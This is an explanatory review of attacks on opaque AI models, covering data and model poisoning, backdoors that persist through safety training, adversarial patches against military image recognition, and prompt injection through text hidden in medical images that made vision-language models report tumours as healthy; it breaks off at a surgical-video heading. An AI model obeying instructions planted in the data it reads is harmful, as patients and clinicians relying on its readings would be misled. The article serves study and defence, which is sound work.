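# Security weaknesses of opaque AI models in defence, finance, healthcare and education

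## What makes a model opaque and where it can be attacked

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples well enough. The finished model then applies those numbers to new cases. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, armed forces to pick out vehicles in aerial photographs, and exam boards to mark essays. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the people who rely on them cannot tell from the model's workings why it gives a particular output. Much of the criticism of opacity concerns fairness, since a borrower who is refused a loan has no reasons to contest. Opacity is also a security concern, because if nobody can read a model, an attacker may be able to tamper with it unnoticed.

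### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. The first is secrecy. A lender may not tell applicants how its credit score works, either to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the formula. The second is a lack of technical literacy. If a city publishes the source code of the program that assigns children to schools, a parent who cannot read code learns nothing from it. The third is scale and complexity, which can keep even experts from understanding a model. The engineers who built a phone's face recognition can inspect every parameter, but no single parameter represents a feature such as a nose.

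Disclosure removes the opacity that comes from secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of technical literacy, but neither does much about the opacity that comes from scale. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives figures for neural networks, which are models made of many simple connected units. LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, has about 60,000 parameters. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits in total, so there are 2^6272 possible images, and testers will only ever try a tiny fraction of them. BERT, a language model from 2018, has about 345 million parameters.

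### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on AI security use "black box" in two senses, often without saying which. Berghoff and colleagues use "black-box property" to mean that neural networks are opaque. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "black-box" to describe an attacker's knowledge and access in its current taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In a black-box attack, the attacker has black-box access: they know little or nothing about the system and can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access means being able to read the parameters, and NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data and the model's design. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the design but not the parameters.

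Having access to a model's parameters is different from understanding how it produces its outputs. A hospital that downloads a neural network, parameters included, has white-box access to a model that may still be opaque to all its staff. A bank that scores customers with a ten-line points table stored on its own server has a model that is easy to understand, but outsiders have only black-box access to it.

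### Where an attacker can reach a triage model

Suppose a hospital builds a model that ranks people arriving at its emergency department by urgency. The model takes in a chest X-ray, vital signs and the referral letter, and gives the triage nurse a score from one to five. The system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it or learn from it. Which points matter depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. A patient who wants to be seen sooner can alter his own referral letter but little else, whereas a criminal gang that wants a ransom may already have access to the hospital's servers.

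Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity so that it produces the outputs the attacker wants, and compromising privacy. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add getting round the owner's restrictions on use. A draft successor from November 2026, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), keeps attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge as headings. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as give answers. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. The names below come from the 2025 edition.

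The hospital first collects past cases, and an outside contractor labels each one with the urgency it turned out to deserve. An attacker who can insert or alter some of these records can carry out data poisoning. Availability poisoning, the crudest form, makes the model less accurate overall, so ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen patients. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the referral letter, and to behave normally without it. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels, because clean-label poisoning works even when the contractor labels the poisoned records honestly, though it typically takes more of them.

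Vassilev and colleagues concede that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. They document cases involving a Microsoft chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what the public sent them after release. If the hospital retrains its model every quarter on new admissions, an attacker could poison it in the same way, but more slowly.

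Few hospitals would train such a model from scratch. This one downloads a general-purpose model from a public repository and adjusts it on its own records, a step known as fine-tuning. Whoever published the model may have tampered with it. NIST calls this model poisoning and classes it as a supply-chain attack. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the tampering, and researchers have shown backdoors that persist through both a downstream user's fine-tuning and additional safety training. Engineers also often compress large models to run on cheap machines by storing their parameters at lower precision. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a language model looked benign at full precision but became harmful once compressed. A hospital that tested only the original could therefore miss harmful behaviour in the compressed copy it deployed.

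Once the system is running, anyone who supplies an input can attack it. In an evasion attack, the input is an adversarial example, such as an X-ray with slight, deliberate changes that make the model misread it. In prompt injection, the input, such as a referral letter, contains text that a language model follows as an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model consume far more computing time than usual, and in an emergency department the delay alone can harm patients.

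Black-box access is enough for many of these attacks. An attacker can send inputs and watch how the answers change, and recent techniques find a working adversarial example this way with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, use full white-box access to build adversarial examples against it, and try them on the hospital's model, where they often work too. This tendency is known as transfer. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring the image.

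The model's scores can also leak information about its training data and the model itself. Attackers can use membership inference to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which matters if, for example, everyone in that set has the same rare disease. In model extraction, they use queries to build a working imitation of the model. This is often a step towards other attacks, because a good imitation gives them some of the benefits of white-box access. If the hospital feeds the score straight into its bed-booking software, an attacker who controls the score can also control the bookings.

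The last point of attack is the nurse who acts on the score. The NIST taxonomy has no separate class for attacks on the person who acts on a result, though it mentions them in places. In one experiment it describes, researchers planted instructions that made a chatbot persuade its user to reveal their name, which was then leaked to the attacker. The taxonomy also cites evidence that programmers who rely too heavily on AI coding assistants may write less secure code. Similarly, a nurse who has stopped questioning the scores will pass a manipulated one to the ward.

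### Does opacity make any of this worse?

In *Decoding the Black Box*, Tallam (2025) writes of "systemic vulnerabilities inherent in opaque, black-box models" across defence, finance, healthcare and education, but the paper's two detailed case studies do not isolate the effect of opacity. One is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot in NIST's list, which began producing hate speech within hours of its launch in 2016 because Twitter users fed it hate speech. A fully readable chatbot that learned from the same users would probably have produced hate speech too. The other is the algorithm that set A-level grades in the UK in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It disadvantaged students from under-resourced schools, but this harm did not result from an attack.

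The claim that opacity makes a model less secure is easier to test in three parts: that opacity makes attacks easier to carry out, hides them from the defender, and slows recovery. An ideal test would compare the results of the same attack on a readable model and an unreadable one.

The evidence mostly contradicts the claim that opaque models are easier to attack. In 2004 researchers showed they could fool spam filters built on linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of an email and are among the most readable models. Others have since poisoned linear regressions and extracted decision trees from commercial services. Readability can even help the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues report that one team used explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, to choose small backdoor triggers for malware detectors.

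Keeping a model's parameters private rules out some white-box attacks, which are stronger than black-box ones. Berghoff and colleagues doubt that this protection lasts. They write that defences against adversarial examples may hold while attackers do not know how they work, but that attackers overcome them once they find out, which defenders should expect in most cases. The same paper traces adversarial examples partly to the huge number of parameters and possible inputs, which also makes a network unreadable. Complex models may well be easier to fool, then, because of this shared cause rather than their opacity.

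Berghoff and colleagues give a better argument that opacity hides attacks. A competent programmer can find a malicious line by reading an ordinary program, but nobody can translate the inside of a deep neural network into terms that show how it operates. Defenders therefore have to wait for malicious behaviour, which a backdoored model shows only when somebody presents the trigger. Testing does not help much, because natural data almost never contain the trigger and accuracy looks normal. In their example, a network reads ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. They conclude that poisoning is very hard to detect after training, so their remedies protect the training process instead of inspecting the model: documenting the training, protecting the intermediate files against tampering, or using data that a trustworthy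 party has certified.

Two points weaken the argument somewhat. First, it is a little too strong to say that opaque models cannot be inspected, since researchers have built tools that look for backdoors inside trained models. Vassilev and colleagues list several of these tools and their limits. Many assume a fixed trigger pattern, and one requires training thousands of models for comparison. They still judge that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters as they often can audit open-source software. Second, a readable model does not always reveal poisoning. In a list of rules, a line that sends everyone with a certain phrase in their letter to the back of the queue would stand out. But in a linear model, poisoned data might only move the weight on blood pressure from 0.31 to 0.24, and a reader who does not know the right value has no reason to object.

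Opacity also makes recovery harder. If the hospital discovered a backdoor in a model made of written rules, someone could delete the offending line the same day. With a neural network, engineers have to prune, fine-tune or retrain the model, and retraining on the same records brings the backdoor back unless they first find the poisoned ones. Poison forensics can trace a detected attack back to its source in the training set, but only someone who holds that set can use it. Secrecy therefore hinders recovery as much as complexity does. If a vendor keeps the training data to itself, the hospital can do little except wait for the vendor.

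Engineers distinguish robustness from resilience because an emergency department must keep treating patients even when its model fails. A robust model continues to give correct answers under disturbances that its designers foresaw. Adversarial training, for example, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. This makes a model harder to fool with similar attacks, but usually reduces its accuracy. Resilience is the ability to maintain or restore an essential function, even after a disturbance that nobody foresaw. It is a property of the emergency department as a whole more than of the model, and depends partly on nurses who can still rank patients by hand. The case for planning beyond robustness has grown stronger. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look powerful but quickly fail against attacks their designers had not considered. In June 2026,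 NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI (NIST, 2026).

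## Defence: altered images that defeat military image recognition

Armed forces use image recognition to search more aerial photographs and video than their analysts could view. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article on the security of military AI, lists reconnaissance, target identification and battlefield assessment among the uses. It describes an attack on an enemy target as a chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An error in the first two steps affects the rest, because forces won't track a vehicle that the software missed.

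An opponent can try to cause such an error with an adversarial example. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which is meant to fool the human eye, an adversarial pattern is meant to fool the software. To a person, it may look like faint grain in a photograph or a garish poster on the roof of a car.

### The arithmetic of a small change

The simplest image recogniser is a linear one. Suppose it takes a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness x (0 for black, 1 for white) by a fixed weight w, and adds up the results:

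score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Here b is a constant, and a score above zero means "vehicle". Now let an attacker change every pixel by at most a small amount ε. If δᵢ stands for the change to pixel i, the score moves by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. No single product can be larger than ε|wᵢ|, so the whole shift can be no larger than

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀₀|).

The attacker reaches this limit by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one, each by exactly ε (leaving aside pixels that are already fully black or white). With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100. An ε of 0.03, about eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, then shifts the score by 3, so a picture that scored 1.5 now scores −1.5. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, the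 probability it assigns to the picture showing a vehicle drops from 82% to 18%.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the pushes up and down cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, random changes of plus or minus 0.03 typically move the score by about 0.03, a hundredth of the change caused by the deliberate pattern. The attacker's advantage comes from changing thousands of pixels so that they all push the score the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), concluding that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Other researchers at the time blamed the networks' non-linear behaviour.

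This weakness does not depend on opacity. Anyone can read the model's 10,000 weights and follow the calculation by hand, and an attacker can use those weights to work out how to alter the image. The defender can use the same calculation to show that no change of this size can overturn a score above 3, and so knows which decisions are safe. For an opaque model such as a large neural network, that limit is much harder to calculate, so the defender can't easily measure how vulnerable the model is.

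### From linear models to printed patches

In a deep network, each pixel's influence depends on all the others, so no pixel has a single fixed weight. For very small changes, however, the network still behaves almost linearly, and the gradient can be used in place of the weights. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. Software computes it with the same procedure used to train the network. The one-step attack uses the gradient to move each pixel by ε in the direction that pushes the output toward a wrong answer. A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and trims the total change to any pixel back to ε whenever it exceeds that limit.

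Gradient attacks need white-box access. An attacker with only black-box access can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, but an army will rarely let its enemy send test images to its targeting software. The remaining option is to design the altered image on a substitute model and transfer it to the real one, which often works because models trained on similar images tend to learn similar cues. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call transfer the most realistic of the three routes. Owners usually guard the parameters that white-box attacks need and can limit the queries that gradient estimation needs, but a transfer attack uses the real model only once.

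All three routes, as described so far, assume that the attacker can edit the image file. Somebody hiding a truck from a drone has to change the truck instead. They control only a small area of the picture, but they can change the colours in that area as much as they like. In the linear example, turning 300 average pixels, 3% of the picture, from black to white or white to black could also move the score by 3. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern stuck to an object, works on this principle.

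A patch has to work from many angles, in changing light and after a printer has altered its colours, so designers optimise it over thousands of simulated views. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes a typical procedure for attacking a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain something. The software pastes the current patch into training images, rotates, rescales and recolours it, and finds the highest objectness score. It then adjusts the patch to lower the sum of that score, a penalty for colours that printers reproduce badly, and a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur anyway.

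### What the tests on aerial images found

Much of the published evidence comes from digital tests, in which researchers pasted the patch into existing pictures. Den Hollander and colleagues hid aeroplanes this way in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). One pattern worked on several types of plane while covering only a small part of each, and patches of random noise of similar size had much less effect. The researchers left testing real patches on real planes to future work.

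*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) describes 24 patches for hiding buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures. Most of them cut detection significantly, but most were also easier to detect than the vehicles, so a defender could train a second model to look for patches. Two black-and-white designs mostly escaped that model because they looked so unlike the patches it had learned from. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) tried to make patches harder to detect by limiting how visible their colours are. Faint colours may work less well on a real runway than in an image file, because haze and a cheap sensor can wash them out.

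Synthetic aperture radar makes images from radio echoes, and military recognition software identifies vehicles in them. An attacker can try to fool the software by placing metal corner reflectors, which return strong echoes, around a vehicle. In the simulations in *SAIPAS* (2025), well-chosen arrangements fooled the target model 69.1% of the time on average, compared with 7.4% for random arrangements that covered the same angles. The attacker did not need to know the radar's viewing direction. The success rate fell to 37.0% when the training views were 90 degrees apart. The study included no field tests, so these results depend on how accurately the simulation models radar echoes.

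Researchers have also flown cameras over printed patches. Du and colleagues placed theirs on and around cars, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that objectness dropped by between 25% and 85%. Woo and Lee report on patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs and 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the cars. The cameras looked down from about 40 metres in a side street and about 60 metres over a car park, and the attacker had full access to the detector, the widely used YOLOv3. In the side street, the roof patches cut the average objectness score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the car park, the range was 21% to 75%. The ground strips had done best in the digital tests but were weaker outdoors, at 43% and 75%.

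These figures are less alarming than they look, because they measure the detector's average confidence, and a car whose score halves may still be above the threshold for an alert. The two sets of results also may not be independent, since their ranges nearly coincide and Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites another publication. Their digital tests included a patch with a random pattern as a control. The detector scored 56.2 out of 100 for overall accuracy without a patch, 20.0 with the random roof patch and 6.0 with the optimised one. So about 36 of the 50 points lost came from just covering part of the roof. Woo and Lee credit the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their confidence figures support this better, as the optimised patch reduced confidence by 73% and the random patch by 29%.

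The most careful recent test, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found that decals had little effect on object detectors in simulation. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured which colours their printer could produce and allowed only decals that would fit on one flat panel of a vehicle. They also accounted for distance, because when each pixel of an aerial image covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and a design with 256 elements across loses most of its detail. They compared every decal with a control of the same size, and none of the four detectors did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the optimised decal than with the control. Segmentation models, which label every pixel, were sometimes more vulnerable.

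When Shrestha and colleagues printed the decals and photographed them, they detected no effect. Their experiment was too small to tell a working attack from a useless one, because its upper limit on the real success rate was 13.3% and the simulation had predicted 12.1%. They point out that Hartnett and colleagues, who also tested printed patches from overhead, found the attack much harder than earlier work implied. A printed patch can probably weaken a known detector at low altitude. It is still unclear whether it would hide a military vehicle from an unknown system that flies higher and carries several sensors.

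### Training, certificates and a broken year of defences

The standard defence is adversarial training. In ordinary training, software adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the model's error L on each picture x with its correct label y. Adversarial training adds an attack inside each step:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε ]

The inner maximum is the most damaging change to each training picture, and the software usually searches for it with PGD. Each search takes several passes through the network, so training needs several times as much computation as usual. *ARMOR* (2026), which deals with radar target recognition on small computers, reports that robust models often need wider or deeper networks. These larger networks also need more computation for every prediction, which matters on a drone with limited power.

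Defended models tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. In Fenaux and colleagues' averages for CIFAR-10, a test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, undefended models labelled 94.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and defended models 87.7%. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores each one against a standard set of strong white-box attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with an ε of 8/255, almost the same size of change as in the linear example. Later that year, Amini and colleagues raised this to 75.3% with a method called MeanSparse. After a decade of work on a simple benchmark, the best of these models still misclassified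 about a quarter of the pictures when the attacker had full access to the model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90%, since some altered pictures no longer clearly show the labelled object.

A benchmark score only describes the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. For the linear model the proof takes one line: the score has to be further from zero than ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For large networks the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability p above one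 half, the answer cannot change within a radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ at 0.5 and "truck" winning 84% of the time, R is about 0.5. The intuition is that a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't shift many of the votes.

R measures the total change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.7, so a certificate of 0.5 does not cover even that change, let alone a printed patch.

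Certificates for patches exist too, but they work differently. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers different parts of the picture in turn, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, and compares the model's answers. It certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image. This result is useful for photographs with one large object in the middle, but an aerial picture may contain fifty small vehicles, and a roof patch hides much of each.

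Researchers want proofs because unproven defences have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference, all of which their designers claimed could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, often by accident. Some added a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, some added randomness, and others made the gradient vanish or explode as it passed through many layers. Standard attacks failed because they could not use the gradient to find harmful changes to the image, although such changes still existed.

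Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training did not depend on blocking the gradient, which is one reason it became the standard. The seven defences relied on a kind of secrecy inside the model, which failed once competent researchers examined it. This is also why researchers now take a new defence seriously only after it has been tested against attacks designed specifically for it.

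### DARPA's two programmes

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack rather than one known attack at a time, and realistic ways of testing those defences. Its most visible products are the testing tools, which are free for anyone to use. GARD's teams released Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions, and extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had started. They also published APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. Guaranteed robustness is still some way off because the existing certificates are so narrow.

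Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses a more basic problem: nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* programme page. Most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER is paying for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack real autonomous vehicles and drones in the field.

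SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links between them. SABER's red teams may therefore go well beyond patches and combine physical objects with hacking and radio jamming, as long as the attack makes the AI fail.

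Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two exercises of nine months each, the first with a self-driving ground vehicle and the second with a drone. Each has four experiments, and the red team's score is

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

This R is unrelated to the certified radius. For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to one. If an attack halves the speed and T and C are also 0.5, R is 2. The plan sets targets of 10%, 20% and 40% above the first experiment's score. A team could meet them by preparing the attack faster and more cheaply without slowing the vehicle any further, so the published results will need to include P separately.

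By early December 2026 DARPA had made plans and contracts public, but no exercise results. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The lack of results is not surprising. The plan allows four months of preparation, so if work began when BAE received its award in February 2026, the first exercise would run until early 2027. DARPA may also classify some of its findings.

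### Does secrecy protect?

An army could keep everything about its models secret, and Fenaux and colleagues offer some support for doing so. They ran nine transfer attacks against image classifiers, using 181 models in all, some of which served as the attacker's substitutes. Some models had defences such as adversarial training and others had none. On average, attacks worked better when the substitute and the target both had defences or both had none. Defended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 12.3% of pictures without any attack, 15.7% under the VNI-FGSM attack with an undefended substitute, and 29.5% under the same attack with a defended one. Earlier studies had used only undefended substitutes and so had underestimated the danger to defended models.

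An attacker would therefore like to know whether the target has a defence. To work out what that knowledge is worth, Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice as a game. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's success looks like this:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target: pictures misclassified | Defended target: pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

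If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker picks a defended substitute and gets 36.41%. If the defender secretly uses an undefended model about a fifth of the time, the attacker can no longer be sure of picking a matching substitute, and the best achievable average falls by 0.34 percentage points to 36.07%. Fenaux and colleagues found that secrecy helped the defender by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and test set, and gave no benefit in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the most effective attack, the benefit was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

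Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Strictly speaking they are right, but the effect is tiny. Correctly matching whether the target is defended matters a great deal to an attacker, but one who knows nothing can guess "defended" and will usually be right. Having the defence protects a model far more than hiding it does. In the table, the defence cuts the attacker's best result from 58% to 36%.

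The study tested only the effect of hiding whether a model has a defence. Keeping the parameters secret should help more, but it can still give little protection. One transfer attack, LGV, made undefended CIFAR-10 models misclassify 98.4% of pictures without access to their parameters. However, the substitute models used to create the attack were trained on the same public pictures as the targets, and a military model may have been trained on classified ones. Secrecy may therefore be more effective than in these tests if an army also guards its training images.

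Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case against secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system being used". Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. It doesn't remove flaws, and owners who trust in it have less reason to look for them. Outsiders can't look for them either, whereas Athalye and colleagues could find flaws in the defences of 2018 because these had been published. Openness only helps if somebody looks for flaws and the owner fixes them, a condition that Hall and colleagues credit to the security writer Bruce Schneier.

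Kerckhoffs's rule is hard to apply to image recognition because a neural network has no equivalent of a cipher's short key, which an army can change within a day of losing it. If an enemy captures a drone and copies the model from its memory, the army has to retrain the model and update every other drone, and the same patches may well work against a new model trained on the same pictures. Secrecy is therefore a poor main defence for equipment that flies over enemy territory, but it is an easy extra layer to add, provided that the army has tested the model on the assumption that the enemy already has a copy.

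An army can also keep a model secret from the enemy while letting its own testers examine it. The danger is greater when a supplier withholds the parameters or training data from the armed force that buys the system, because the buyer then can't run the white-box tests that an enemy with a captured drone could. SABER may quantify how much an attacker's level of access matters. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the agency will release different amounts of information about each system for this purpose.

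## Healthcare: instructions hidden in medical images and surgical video

In healthcare, the person who submits an image may have a reason to alter it. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument using US medical billing. Suppose an insurer will pay to remove a mole only if its classifier labels a photograph of the mole malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, but the insurer might notice, because skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Adding a faint adversarial pattern to the patient's own photograph avoids that problem. If the dermatologist does this only with borderline moles, a human reviewer will struggle to show that anything is wrong. Insurers could also have a motive to alter images, to avoid paying, and a drug company might want to make patients'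 scans look better after treatment.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same group, had already shown that such attacks could work. The group trained three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, which labelled 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% of unaltered images correctly. A white-box PGD attack, the many-step gradient method from the defence case, reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. When the researchers built the attack on a substitute model instead, accuracy fell to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%. The substitute had the same architecture as the target, which makes it easier for an attack to transfer. Assuming a shared architecture was fairly realistic, since most successful medical classifiers of the time started from one of a few public networks.

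As of 2019, nobody had found an attack of this kind in real healthcare, but Finlayson and colleagues pointed to milder versions of the same behaviour. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested billing for the component conditions instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the input to get the desired output, a tactic that also works on readable software.

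### Why a picture can carry instructions

Those classifiers could only return a label and a probability. A vision-language model accepts pictures and text together and answers in sentences, so a hospital can use it to describe a scan, fill in a form or watch an operation. This flexibility makes prompt injection possible. The software converts the hospital's request and the picture into lists of numbers and passes both to the same network as one sequence. The network also reads any writing in the picture. Markers in the sequence show where the request ends and the picture begins, but the model has learned to use them only from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces the boundary.

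Anyone who can add text to an image can attempt to hide instructions in it, without gradients, a substitute model or knowledge of the target model's parameters. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review of health systems, distinguishes direct injection, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own request, from indirect injection, where it is in material from another source. That material could be a scan, a referral letter or, for a model that marks schoolwork, a student's essay.

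Direct injection can drastically change medical advice. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models real patients' notes and malicious instructions. The instructions reduced how often OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination from 88% of cases to 6%, and increased how often it suggested dangerous drug combinations from 1% to 61%. GPT-4o was no more resistant than the older GPT-4. However, this attack requires control of the request itself, which few outsiders could get in a hospital.

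### Eighteen cancer cases

An outsider is more likely to control an image than the typed request that accompanies it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. There were three cases each of liver CT, liver MRI, liver ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and stained tissue slides, chosen because the tumours looked highly suspicious. Each model had to describe the image and fill in a template. The attacks added a short instruction to report the organ as healthy, placed in the typed request, in the image, or in another image sent just before it.

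The researchers ran 594 attacks in all, and a doctor scored every answer. Refusals counted as harmless, as did answers that reported no abnormality but included text stating that the model had been instructed to leave it out.

| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
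| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The increase was statistically significant for every model. Even without an attack, the best of the four overlooked about one in six conspicuous tumours (middle column), so none of them was fit to read scans alone. The attacks worked on every type of image, raising the miss rate by about 32 percentage points on average for ultrasound and endoscopy and by about 60 for CT and tissue slides.

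A doctor would probably notice large white letters on a scan, so the researchers also tried dark grey text on a nearly black background, and text in a tiny font. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many tumours with these versions as with large, clear text. Faint text worked less well on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of tumours with clear text and 14% with faint text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. Claude 3 Opus had missed 35% with no attack, so the faint text probably had no effect on it. The gap between 14% and 35% also gives an idea of how imprecise results from 18 patients are.

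Clusmann and colleagues then tried three defences: a sentence in the request reminding the model to behave ethically, a second copy of the model that checked for malicious content and could replace the first answer, and both together. None of them helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. The second copy was exposed to the same attack because it looked at the same image and read the same hidden text. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder alone cut the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. The researchers credit Anthropic's safety training, but they cannot confirm this because the companies don't publish how they train their models.

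### False readouts on surgical video

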